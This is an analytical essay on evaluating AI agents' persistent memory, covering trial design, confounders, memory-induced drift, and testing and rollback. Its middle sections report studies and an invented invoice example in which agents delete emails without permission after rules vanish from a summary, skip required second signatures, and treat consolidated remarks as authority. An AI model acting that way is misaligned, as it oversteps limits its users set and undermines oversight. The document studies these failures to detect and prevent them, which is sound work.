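Memory should most directly affect how often people have to correct the same mistake again. An invoice agent can't be expected to know about a supplier's exception the first time, so only the second and later mistakes count as memory failures. Repeated mistakes also need to be counted in the control group, since its agents will repeat some mistakes and not others.

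Counting only repeated corrections can also make the trial much smaller. Suppose 30 of every 100 jobs need a correction, 12 of those corrections repeat an earlier one, and memory prevents half of the repeats. The overall correction rate then falls from 30 to 24 percent, while repeated corrections fall from 12 to 6 per 100 jobs. Detecting the drop in repeated corrections takes about 25 teams per group, instead of 59 for the overall rate at the same correlation, because corrections that memory couldn't have prevented no longer add noise.

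The company should choose one main measure before the trial starts. If memory has no real effect and the company tests six independent measures at the 5 percent significance level, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. Staff also know whether their agent has memory, and those who like the feature may overlook the agent's mistakes. To check for this, someone who doesn't know which group a job came from should grade a sample of jobs from both groups.

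### Better models and more practised users

Without a control group, a firm can easily mistake the effects of other changes for learning. The blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that among Anthropic's own engineers, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the engineers' four additional months of practice could both have contributed to these gains. A firm that saw similar gains after installing a memory feature would probably credit the memory.

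Users' practice alone may have a sizeable effect. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points when they also adjusted for the model, use case and country.

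Some of this difference may not come from practice. People who got poor results may have left, and early users may have been more skilled to begin with. Claude judged which conversations succeeded. The adjustments don't cover whether a user had a memory feature switched on, so memory could account for part of the difference. Still, 4 points is two thirds of the effect in the sample-size calculation, so a firm that compared its agents' first month with their seventh could easily mistake its users' growing experience for learning by the agents.

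Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 percent of sessions ended in a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level or above. These are different people, so the comparison doesn't show that training a novice would double the success rate. But if new staff learn the work while the agent builds up its notes, their progress could account for much of the improvement.

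People also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, but after roughly 750 sessions the figure passes 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 percent of work steps to 9 percent. A firm measuring how much help its agent needs would therefore see a decline if it counted approvals and an increase if it counted interruptions.

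### Easier work and better instructions

The work given to an agent can change as staff learn what it does well and send it more of that. The mix can shift quickly, and not always towards easier work. In the three months to February 2026, the typical request on Claude's consumer service became slightly simpler. Anthropic estimates that the schooling needed to understand it fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and that the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Among coding sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 percent.

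A shift of that size in the mix of jobs can make an agent appear to improve when it has learned nothing. If staff correct 40 percent of an agent's repairs and 20 percent of its other work, reducing repairs from 33 to 19 percent of jobs lowers the overall correction rate from 26.6 to 23.8 percent. Random assignment prevents this error at the start, but staff may later give harder jobs to an agent that remembers their habits, which would hide part of its gain. A fixed rule for assigning jobs, such as sending the agent every invoice from a certain list of suppliers, keeps the two groups' work comparable.

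Instructions written by people can be even easier to mistake for learned memory, since they often contain the same lessons. ZenML reports that Anthropic's staff found simple instruction files remarkably effective at steering Claude Code, which loads them at the start of each session. The files could also grow long enough to crowd the context. In Zhou and colleagues' test, agents also followed more of a user's rules once the researchers put those rules into the context.

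In a trial, the control teams have more reason to write instructions for their agents, because they keep correcting the same mistakes. If the company lets them, the trial measures what memory adds to what people would have written anyway. Freezing the instructions instead measures the value of memory when nobody writes the lessons down. The first comparison is more useful for deciding whether to buy the feature, but it requires the company to count the hours staff spend writing.

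### New tools and settings

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to an agent when the harness around it grows. It adds tools, skills and specialist agents in stages to 802 existing tasks. In one part of the test, the agents carry no memory from stage to stage, so any change in their results comes from the harness.

On 454 office tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 passed 26.0 percent when it was given only the tools each task required. With the full catalogue of tools, it passed 30.2 percent but used almost three times as many tokens. The best memory method then raised the pass rate to 38.6 percent. If a firm moved from the first set-up to the last and credited memory with the whole 12.6-point rise, it would overstate memory's effect, because a third of the rise came from the switch to the full catalogue.

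Expanding the harness can also do harm. Adding tools lowered scores on earlier tasks by 12.1 percent, adding skills by 13.8 percent and adding specialist agents by 46.4 percent. The project web page for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* lists the largest loss as 34.7 percent, so the size of that loss is uncertain. A firm that added specialist agents and memory in the same month might see its results fall and wrongly blame the memory.

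Keeping the tools the same in both groups doesn't completely solve the problem, because notes can become outdated when tools change. If the firm replaces its invoice system, a saved procedure for the old one may mislead the memory agent, while the agent without memory reads the new instructions. The trial should include this drawback of memory, but the company should record the date of each change so that it can explain a sudden drop in performance. Ke and colleagues' results also varied with the kind of work. On a second set of 63 tasks, most memory methods did no better than agents without memory.

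Even a permission setting can have a large effect. In auto mode, Claude Code does not wait for a person to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, among business customers who had adopted it, users of the mode submitted about 25 percent more finished pieces of code for review. People who chose the mode may have been more productive already. Because Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans, a firm could see human interventions fall sharply overnight with no change in what its agents know.

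### What the published customer results were compared with

The strongest published evidence from everyday work comes from A/B tests at GitHub. Such tests normally assign users or jobs at random to one of two versions. When the coding agent had memory, developers accepted 90 percent of its proposed changes, compared with 83 percent without it. The share they didn't accept fell from 17 to 10 percent, which a team that uses the agent heavily might notice. Positive feedback on the code review agent's comments rose only from 75 to 77 percent.

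GitHub reports that differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests if memory had no effect. For the coding agent, reaching that level takes about 900 proposed changes per group if the changes are independent. But changes in the same repository share its memory, so their outcomes may be correlated. GitHub doesn't say whether it assigned repositories, users or individual jobs to the groups, or whether it adjusted for correlation. If each repository supplied 50 changes with a correlation of 0.05 and GitHub didn't adjust for it, a result exactly at GitHub's limit would occur by chance about once in 60 tests. That is still fairly good evidence that memory helped, but GitHub doesn't say how long the test ran, so the result can't show whether the gain grows over months.

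The customer results that Anthropic publishes are much harder to use. Rakuten reports 97 percent fewer first-pass errors, 27 percent lower cost and 34 percent shorter delays, but Anthropic doesn't give the starting error rate, the number of jobs, the period or the version that Rakuten used for comparison. A 97 percent fall could be from 60 errors per 100 jobs to about two, which would make a large difference to an office, or from three per 1,000 jobs to almost none, which might go unnoticed. If Rakuten was comparing against an older system, the new model and harness could explain much of the change.

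Harvey's sixfold rise in completion rates means its agents completed at most a sixth of their tasks before, since no rate can exceed 100 percent. According to Anthropic, the figure came from Harvey's own tests, and the agents remembered workarounds for problems with file types and tools. Remembering one workaround can allow an agent to complete every task that had failed for the same reason. This would be a real benefit of memory, but the figure is a poor guide for a firm whose agents already finish most of their work. An engineer could perhaps have achieved the same result by adding the workaround to the agents' instructions.

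Two Anthropic announcements cite Wisedocs, a company that checks documents. In the first, Wisedocs credits memory with making verification 30 percent faster. According to the second, its reviews run 50 percent faster with a different feature, a separate grader that checks the agent's work against written criteria. The two figures may describe different systems, and neither comes with a control. A firm that adopted both features at once couldn't tell which had saved the time.

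A buyer can ask the vendor for the same customer's results with memory turned off, on the same model and during the same weeks. Anthropic included runs without memory in its own database tests, so the request is reasonable.

### Replaying old jobs with dated memories

A firm with one accounts team can't run a randomised trial, but it can rerun old jobs with copies of the agent's memory from different dates. For example, it could save the memory at the end of January, March and June, then select invoices that arrived in July. The agent would process each invoice four times in fresh sessions, once with each saved memory and once with an empty one. This extends the frozen-memory comparison described earlier to several dates.

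The firm needs to start saving copies of the memory store early, because vendors may delete old versions. If it runs a dream (a memory review) every month, it can also save the store before and after each one to test whether the review helped.

Running the same invoices each time also reduces the number needed. Suppose that out of every 100 invoices, the June memory turns 12 from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, a gain of six points. Detecting this gain would take about 390 invoices, compared with 855 per group for separate, independent jobs. A firm that has listed its unstated practices can make sure to include invoices where they apply.

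The main danger is that a memory contains the answers to the test jobs. If one of those jobs is an invoice from July, a note from August may name the person who approved it, and a dream that ran in August may have read the job's log. Using only memories saved before the test jobs began avoids most such leaks. GitHub did this in an offline test, where agents built up their memory on tasks older than the ones in the evaluation. Memory improved precision, the proportion of review comments that were correct, by 3 percent, and recall, the proportion of real problems the agent found, by 4 percent. These gains are small, as was memory's effect on feedback in GitHub's live test of the same agent.

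Answers can also leak through the files around the agent. By November the ledger lists who approved each July invoice, so the tester has to restore the ledger and email folders to their state on the day the invoice arrived. The tester can also give the agent its memory and an invoice number, without the invoice itself, and ask who approved it. If the agent names the right person more often than chance, the tester should look for a leak. A general rule about the supplier may stay in the memory, because the agent was supposed to learn it.

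When an agent replays an old job, the tester should also set the date that the harness supplies back to the date of the original job. Couchbase, a database company, found that models interpret a stored "yesterday" as the day before the current date, even when the note is months old. If the agent replays a July job in November without this change, a July note that a manager is away "until next week" will mislead it.

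Replay can measure accuracy and the cost of running the model, but it can't show how much staff time memory saves, because nobody is there to answer questions or make corrections. If staff approved the agent's July drafts with few changes, the accepted answers may also favour the memory it was using then, so someone who hasn't seen the drafts should decide the right answers for a sample of jobs. Replaying more invoices still tests only one history of notes, so a company with several teams should replay work from each.

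## Finding out whether memory has made an agent worse or different

Replaying old jobs can also show that memory does harm. Memory can lower an agent's capability, so that the invoice agent routes fewer invoices correctly in June than it did in March. It can also change the agent's conduct without changing its capability. The agent might still choose the right manager but stop asking for the second signature that large invoices need. Either change is drift if memory caused it and nobody decided on it.

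An average score can hide the ways memory has made an agent worse or different. *Hippo* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) tested several memory methods on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a method called AWM, which saves reusable routines, lowered average success slightly, from 39.0 to 37.1 percent, but success fell 4.2 points on the shopping site and rose 2.2 on the discussion forum. With GPT-5.6 Sol, AWM left the average almost unchanged, but results varied two to six times as much between complete runs. This variation grew on all five sites, though three runs give only a rough measure of it. A firm whose agent happened to collect bad notes could therefore be worse off than the average suggests.

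### Stores that grow and notes that get rewritten

Song and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software tasks. At intervals they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on a fixed set of 50 unseen ones, without letting it learn from the tests. AWM and another method, ReasoningBank, helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory on both sets, and did so earlier on the unseen tasks. By the 400th task, ReasoningBank had stored 665 entries and AWM 270.

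The researchers suggest that new entries crowd useful older ones out of the context, and that agents keep reusing lessons that were wrong from the start. In the WebArena tests, an agent sometimes answered "none" after an incomplete search and happened to be right. A system that checks only the result will save the incomplete search as an example to follow.

Their own method, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each learning task and compares them. It records a lesson when some attempts fail, or succeed for bad reasons, and it replaces conflicting entries with new ones that specify when they apply. After 400 tasks, Hippo had 83 entries and solved 86 percent of the original tasks and 82 percent of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either of the other methods. A version that only added entries scored 14 points lower on the original tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones.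 Hippo would be hard to use in an accounts office, which can't send the same invoice eight times to compare the results.

Consolidating memories can itself make an agent worse. When Song and colleagues let the model repeatedly rewrite and merge existing entries, its success rate on WebArena fell to 54.6 percent, compared with 64.2 percent without memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect using 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19. Chance may explain part of the drop from a perfect score, but it would have affected both methods.

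The rewriting went wrong in several ways. The model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, and it left out the conditions under which a lesson held. Later rewrites then built on those errors. Stronger models also declined when the researchers let a coding agent manage its own memory on a similar set of puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
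| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Luck probably exaggerates the fall from the best score, as it does with the forgetting measure. The comparison with no memory is more reliable. By that measure, after 400 steps, memory still raised Sonnet 5's score by eight points but lowered GPT-5.5's by ten.

Accumulating notes and consolidating them can therefore both do harm, and whether they do may depend on what the agent keeps. Zhang and colleagues found that plain records of past attempts often worked as well as the lessons drawn from them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested records and lessons separately and together, with three models on three sets of tasks. Adding lessons to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. It seems safest to keep the original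 records, correct individual lessons when there is evidence against them, and avoid rewriting the whole store after every job.

A firm can't assume a method that worked with one model will work with another. In the same study, a method called ExpeL raised success on household tasks from 70 to 88 percent with Qwen3-Coder-Next but lowered it from 29 to 7 percent with Llama-4-Scout.

Stores kept as ordinary folders can also become disorganised. *Filesystem Memory Audited* reports that as stores grew, only the strongest of the managing agents tested kept them in order. Good organisation roughly halved the cost of searching large amounts of material, but it didn't improve any agent's answers. An untidy folder is therefore a reason to expect higher costs, but not evidence that the agent has started making more mistakes.

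### Outdated facts and copied mistakes

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong a month later. The scores mentioned earlier, 0.21 for an agent that only added notes and 0.31 for one without memory, match those in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulation, the correct way to use a tool reversed partway through. The scores come only from the period of full reversal, and a program with fixed rules did the tasks in place of a language model. The experiment therefore shows how much following old notes would lower an agent's score, but not how often a real model would follow them.

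The paper also gives a condition under which memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that an outdated note reaches the context, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the improvement in success that the agent gets from notes that are still correct. Memory lowers performance overall if:

`ξ × η > b`

If an outdated note reaches the context in 60 percent of jobs and the agent follows it in half of those, the note causes errors in 30 percent of jobs. The agent's other notes would have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make up for it.

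Experiments with real models suggest that η varies widely. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements and a question. When they replaced an irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the relevant fact, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. Every new error was the outdated answer. So a weaker model may follow an old note even when the correction is also in its context.

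Deleting the old note would solve this, but the system has to find it first. In *StaleBench* (2026), one system looked for related entries whenever a new fact arrived and let a model edit them. Its searches then returned the current fact first 95 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when updates used a short form of a name and the old entries used the full name.

Memory can still help an agent when some of the remembered facts are outdated. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a database changed partway through a series of questions. Two agents with memory finished with average rewards of 0.565 and 0.500, compared with 0.215 for an agent without it. The better of the two had a separate process that checked its notes against the live database. An office could run similar checks on facts that a system can confirm, such as whether a manager still works there.

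Agents can also copy their own mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, whether or not it was right. They call this "experience following". An agent answering questions about medical records scored 16.9 percent with a fixed set of 100 examples and 13.0 percent when it stored everything it did. Storing only answers that matched the correct ones raised the score to 38.9 percent. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, and they compared against a fixed memory rather than no memory. But the same thing could easily happen to an agent in an accounts office, because many invoices are similar.

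### Preferences, lost rules and changed conduct

An agent can apply a remembered personal preference to unrelated decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios to test this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory records that the user skims novels. The agent chooses quick validation over comprehensive validation. The tool call works, so a check for failed calls would miss the problem.

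Across eight models, memories of this kind moved between 38 and 83 percent of the important settings towards a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories about the user's life. These are worst cases, because the researchers had refined each scenario to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memory and the tool's settings. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove those shared words, the effect fell by 15 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59 percent for GPT-5.4. Memory software can make the problem worse by storing a remark without its context, such as "prefers things quick" without the fact that it was about novels.

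To see how many real tools might be vulnerable to drift, the researchers scanned 6,062 and flagged 10 percent. They then caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those samples are representative, a determined tester could cause drift in about 14 percent of the tools (0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.06). Ordinary use would presumably cause drift in fewer.

An agent's behavior can also change because a rule has disappeared from its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until the harness replaced the long conversation with a summary. When the user then told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of those (about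 37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8 percent) in which the summary kept it.

*Governance Decay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule is the cause. One model broke a policy in 60 percent of tests when its summary left the policy out and in none when the researchers put it back into the same summary. Both studies tested compaction, which summarizes within a single session, rather than learned memory. But consolidation also condenses old records, so it could lose a rule in the same way, and the loss would affect every later session. Keeping the user's rules in a separate list should help there too. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, this preserved more than 90 percent of the rules, while ordinary summaries kept an average of 17 percent.

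Consolidation might also create permission that nobody gave. Suppose a manager remarks that small invoices hardly need checking, and consolidation turns this into "Approve small invoices without checking." *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a test for this that uses pairs of histories containing the same statement but giving it different authority. The tester checks whether consolidation keeps that difference, then whether the agent treats the resulting note as an instruction.

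Some changes in conduct don't come from any particular rule. *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* describes seven models playing four games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Giving the models a longer history of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Replacing the history with made-up cooperative records of the same length restored cooperation, so the records' content mattered, not just their length. An agent that negotiates with suppliers could become less accommodating in this way without getting worse at negotiating.

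### Checks for drift

For the basic check, the firm reruns a fixed set of original tasks every month. Song and colleagues' design is a good template because it also includes unseen tasks, where the decline appeared first. As in the test of unstated practices, the tester uses disposable copies of the agent. Some correct answers will change, for instance when a manager leaves, so someone has to update them without looking at the agent's responses.

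The tester should run the same tasks with memory off as a control. If the control has also got worse, the cause is something other than memory, such as a new tool. If only the agent with memory has got worse, the tester should give a copy of its memory to a fresh agent with the same model and settings. If the fresh agent makes the same mistakes, the cause is in the memory. Otherwise the tester should look at the old agent's files, permissions and unfinished sessions.

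To find the responsible note, the tester removes notes from a copy and reruns the failed tasks. Testing 200 notes one by one would take 200 rounds, but removing half at a time finds a single bad note in about eight, because 2⁸ is 256. Halving fails if two notes each cause the same mistake, because the mistake remains when only one is removed. The tester can then start with an empty memory and add notes back in groups until the mistake returns. Removing an unrelated note of similar length also helps check that the result doesn't change merely because the context is shorter.

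Removing notes won't fix a mistake the agent made by ignoring a good one. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had retrieved the correct fact in 55 of the harder test cases but failed to act on it in 25 of them. The tester should read the session log to see which notes reached the context before deciding that one of them misled the agent. The log will also show retrieval failures like those in Continual-ARC.

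These methods will reveal a change in conduct only if the test set measures conduct. The firm needs a written mandate that lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. The tester turns each line into a task that gives the agent a reason to break it, such as paying an urgent invoice just over the limit for a single signature. The tester records the action the agent took and the settings it used as the result, whether or not the invoice reached the right person. Dabas and colleagues' method adds a useful control, a memory store of the same size filled with neutral notes. Comparing the two stores shows whether the harm comes from what the notes contain or from having notes at all.

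### Diagnosing the invoice agent

Suppose the firm chose 100 test invoices before it switched memory on, and divided them into three groups. It now runs the agent on them with memory off, with the memory saved in June, and with the memory saved in September. The numbers are invented.

| Test invoices | Memory off | June memory | September memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary invoices | 57 correct | 57 correct | 59 correct |
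| 20 from suppliers with unstated exceptions | 3 correct | 13 correct | 19 correct |
| 20 that need a second signature | 20 correct | 20 correct | 12 correct |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 90 |

Since June the agent has learned six more exceptions and begun to skip a financial control, but the total hasn't changed. A manager who saw only the total would conclude that the agent had stopped learning. All eight changes in the last group were for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, that would happen in about one test in 256. The tester repeats the 20 invoices to make sure and gets nearly the same result.

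With memory off, the agent requests all 20 second signatures, so neither the model nor the invoice software caused the problem. A fresh agent with the September memory skips the same eight. The logs show that in each case the agent had read the note "Accounts prefers fast approval. Avoid unnecessary steps." Removing that note from a copy of the memory raises the score from 12 to 18. In the two cases where the agent still skips the signature, it had also opened the record of an August job in which it paid a large invoice with one signature and marked the job as successful. Removing both the note and the record raises the score to 20, while removing two unrelated entries leaves it at 12.

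The version history shows where the note came from. In August, a clerk wrote, "Please get this one through quickly, the supplier is about to stop deliveries." The agent recorded the remark correctly, with the supplier's name. A week later, a consolidation merged it with two similar remarks and dropped the names and the reason. So the memory contained two faults, a preference that had spread and a copied mistake, and the preference may well have caused the mistake.

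The firm deletes the general note, restores the original one and marks the August job as an error. It puts the second-signature rule in a read-only file that loads in every session. Then it reruns all 100 invoices, because the deleted note may also have helped with some of them. Someone still has to check every large invoice the agent has handled since August. A better safeguard would be a payment system that rejects any large invoice without two signatures, whatever the agent remembers.

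### What a test before release can establish

Developers test a model before release and report the results in a system card. If the tests use a fresh agent, they measure how it behaves with an empty memory. If such an agent breaks none of its rules in 300 independent tests, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its true violation rate on such tests is below 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). But that figure doesn't apply to the same agent after six months in an accounts office, because its context now contains text that didn't exist during the tests.

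The experiments above show that memory can change an agent's behavior a lot even when its weights stay the same. The email agent went from no violations in 100 sessions to 30 after one summary. In Dabas and colleagues' experiment, a few harmless facts about the user led models to make much worse choices. Neither case involved an attacker planting text in memory, a risk Anthropic has warned customers about. Yejin Choi's warning that continued learning may invalidate earlier safety tests therefore applies to written memory as well as to changed weights.

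Testing a fresh agent is still useful, because an agent that breaks its rules with an empty memory is unlikely to be safe with a full one. The test can also show that the model can follow a rule in its context. A developer could extend it by repeating the safety tests with several kinds of memory, including neutral notes, months of real notes from customers who agree to share them, and notes chosen to cause trouble. A buyer should check the system card for which of these the developer used, how much work the memory covered, and whether consolidation had run.

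In 2026, independent researchers built many of the parts needed for such tests. *Lost in Context Compaction* provides 750 test cases for each summarising method. *When Memory Becomes Authority* follows a statement from the original conversation through consolidation to the agent's action. But these test particular faults over short histories. None of the studies described here repeated a developer's safety tests on its commercial agent after months of real work. Developers couldn't do that for every customer, because each customer's agent has a different memory. It would be more practical for them to supply safety tests that customers could run on their own agents each month.

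### How far written memory can be undone

The usual reply, which is largely true, is that written memory is much easier to control than changed weights, because people can read it, save versions and go back to an earlier one. The diagnosis above depended on all three. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes software that saves a full snapshot of the memory after every change and can restore one when asked in ordinary language. After a rollback, the software did about 10 percentage points better on questions and summaries than the strongest alternative without full snapshots.

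Reading the stored entries becomes less useful as the store grows. A person could check Hippo's 83 entries in an afternoon, but not the roughly 2,400 records that Xiong and colleagues' medical agent collected when it stored everything. Harmful notes can also seem harmless. For example, no reviewer would expect a remark about skimming novels to affect a catalogue merge.

Restoring an old version also removes everything the agent has learned since. In the example, going back to June would bring back the second signatures but lose six supplier exceptions. Deleting only the bad note keeps the exceptions but may leave the note's effects behind. *More Memory, Worse Agents* points out that a faulty note influences what the agent does, the agent records what it did, and a later review can draw the same faulty lesson from that record. The researchers found that new lessons tended to resemble earlier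 ones, but this correlation doesn't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones. To be safe, a firm should trace which jobs used the bad note and check everything the agent wrote afterwards, which it can do only if it kept the logs.

Restoring an agent's old memory may not restore its old behaviour if the vendor has since changed the model. *StaleBench* warns that memory software can also change how it works between minor releases while its documented interface stays the same. A firm that wants to be able to restore old behaviour should therefore record the versions of the model and the memory software with each snapshot.

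Rollback also can't change anything outside the store. If the agent has copied its mistaken rule into the firm's procedures or an email to a colleague, it may read the rule there in a later session and learn it again. Emails it deleted may be gone, and invoices it paid with one signature remain paid. Rollback can't remove a lesson the vendor has already trained into the model's weights, either.

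## Judging from public evidence whether the change has arrived

Journalists, investors and officials usually can't rerun a firm's old invoices through its agent or read the agent's notes, as the firm can, so they have to judge from benchmarks, company announcements and customers' reports. The best-known published results don't help much, because they come from agents with no memory of earlier work.

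### Why the usual measures miss memory

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of progress in agents. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent attempts each task in six independent runs, so it carries nothing it learns from one run to the next.

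On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that kept notes from a successful run might be able to repeat it. If GPT-5 solved the mixed tasks half the time, making it reliable on all of them would raise its overall success rate from about 50 to 67 percent, but METR's procedure would not show any of that gain.

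The tasks also leave out most of what an agent could learn in a workplace. METR makes them self-contained so that people and agents start on equal terms, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Experienced staff can be several times faster on work they know, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may be able to do only what they do in two or three hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds that real tasks, unlike METR's, are hard to separate from one another.

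The measure is imprecise too. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If notes lengthened that horizon by half, to a little over seven hours, it would still be well inside the range. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise. But in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it may be unable to measure further gains by the strongest agents, whatever their cause.

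Starting with a fresh agent suits METR's purpose of comparing models. It also makes the time horizon a good record of how fast agents are improving without memory. To judge the effect of memory, an outsider would also need the time horizon of the same agent with its memory, which METR doesn't publish.

Most other benchmarks have the same gap. Asawa and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks usually consist of isolated tasks and so test what a model learned before its release. According to *EvoAgentBench*, published in July 2026, existing memory benchmarks mostly test whether an agent retains information, not whether it can reuse a way of working. Running an old benchmark with memory switched on wouldn't solve this, because its designers usually made the problems as different from each other as they could.

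If a vendor pooled what its agents had learned in many jobs and trained its next model on it, as Patel imagines, a fresh copy would do better on METR's tasks, and the improvement would look like an ordinary upgrade. An outsider could check whether the gains were largest in the jobs where the vendor's agents do the most work, but vendors probably also buy the most training data for those jobs. A close race between the leading companies wouldn't show that pooling has failed. Patel notes that earlier sources of feedback, such as people's use of chatbots, haven't given any company a lasting lead.

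### Ranking the possible signs

The table ranks six signs by how well they separate learned memory from better models.

| Sign | How it rules out a better model | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gain that grows with each model generation | Subtracts each model's own score without memory | Benchmark teams, AI companies |
| Performance that rises with service on a fixed model | The model stays the same | Vendors that run live tests, large customers, academics |
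| Firms that keep an older agent for its memory | The firm could have the better model and turns it down | Customers, surveys of buyers |
| Demand to move memory between vendors | Only indirectly, since buyers want the memory without the model | Vendors' documentation, published contracts |
| Shorter onboarding of agents | Hardly at all | Vendors' case studies |
| Fewer repeated corrections | Not at all without a control | Vendors' case studies |

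### Memory gain across model generations

The best public source is the leaderboard of Continual Learning Bench. In late November 2026 it listed twelve systems with each one's average gain across six kinds of work, measured as a share of the improvement still possible. With the full history in the context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.241, Claude Opus 4.7 0.195 and GPT-5.4 0.189. Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.155 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.036. In both the Claude and Gemini pairs, the newer and larger model gained less. This is mild evidence that gains aren't growing with newer models, but a proper comparison needs two generations of the same model line, which the list doesn't include.

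The leaderboard is also out of date. Snorkel AI, which hosts it, gives results on its website for Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks, but none of these models had a published gain on this one. An outsider could therefore easily look up how well the newest models solve tasks, but not how much they improve with experience.

Outsiders should also check how a benchmark calculates its gains. Asawa and colleagues use each system as its own control, but in the website's breakdown of one task, subtracting the gain from the score leaves about 19.76 for all twelve systems. Models from three companies are unlikely to have scored the same without memory, so that table probably uses one baseline for all of them. If so, its gains are the scores minus a constant, and a stronger model will seem to learn more even if it learns nothing. The overall averages don't show this pattern.

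Anthropic claims on its product page that its latest models save better-organised memories and choose more carefully what to remember, but it gives no figures. In the tests described earlier, the gain from memory was smaller for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 on database questions, but larger on NetHack. A rising gain might only mean that a vendor trained its new model on the particular memory folder its own harness uses, or that the model saw a public benchmark's questions in training. The evidence would be much stronger if the gain grew for several companies' models on unpublished tasks.

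### Performance on a fixed model

Lorica has argued that a company's AI should be better on day 500 than on day one. Showing that memory caused the improvement would require monthly results from a controlled trial like the one described earlier. No vendor seems to have published such results by November 2026. GitHub's live test comes closest, but its length is unknown.

Microsoft has reported an improvement of about 5 percent from "procedural memory", which saves successful ways of doing a task, according to a September 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The figure comes from two benchmarks, STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench, so it measures the effect of having this memory, not the effect of months of use. The improvement is also small. If it is relative and the agent previously succeeded on 70 percent of its jobs, the gain is 3.5 percentage points, or fewer than two extra successes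 in 50 jobs.

Customer stories seldom isolate the effect of memory. Anthropic's announcement of dreaming describes a writing agent called Spiral, which takes a user's style and a set of editorial principles from memory. Spiral also has a separate grader that rejects weak drafts, and it uses a stronger model for drafting than for talking to the user. If its drafts improved, any of these could be the reason. Even with a fixed model and harness, improvement could come from more practised users or easier work, as it can inside a firm.

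METR has said it plans to use randomised trials as well as benchmarks to measure what AI can do. It doesn't say that any of the trials will cover memory, but an independent trial of memory would be more convincing than a vendor's own.

### What buyers do

Business Standard points out that two companies could use the same model but have very different stores of experience. It adds that research has not yet shown that such a store is a measurable asset. If it were a large asset, some firms might refuse a better model because they would lose what the old agent had learned.

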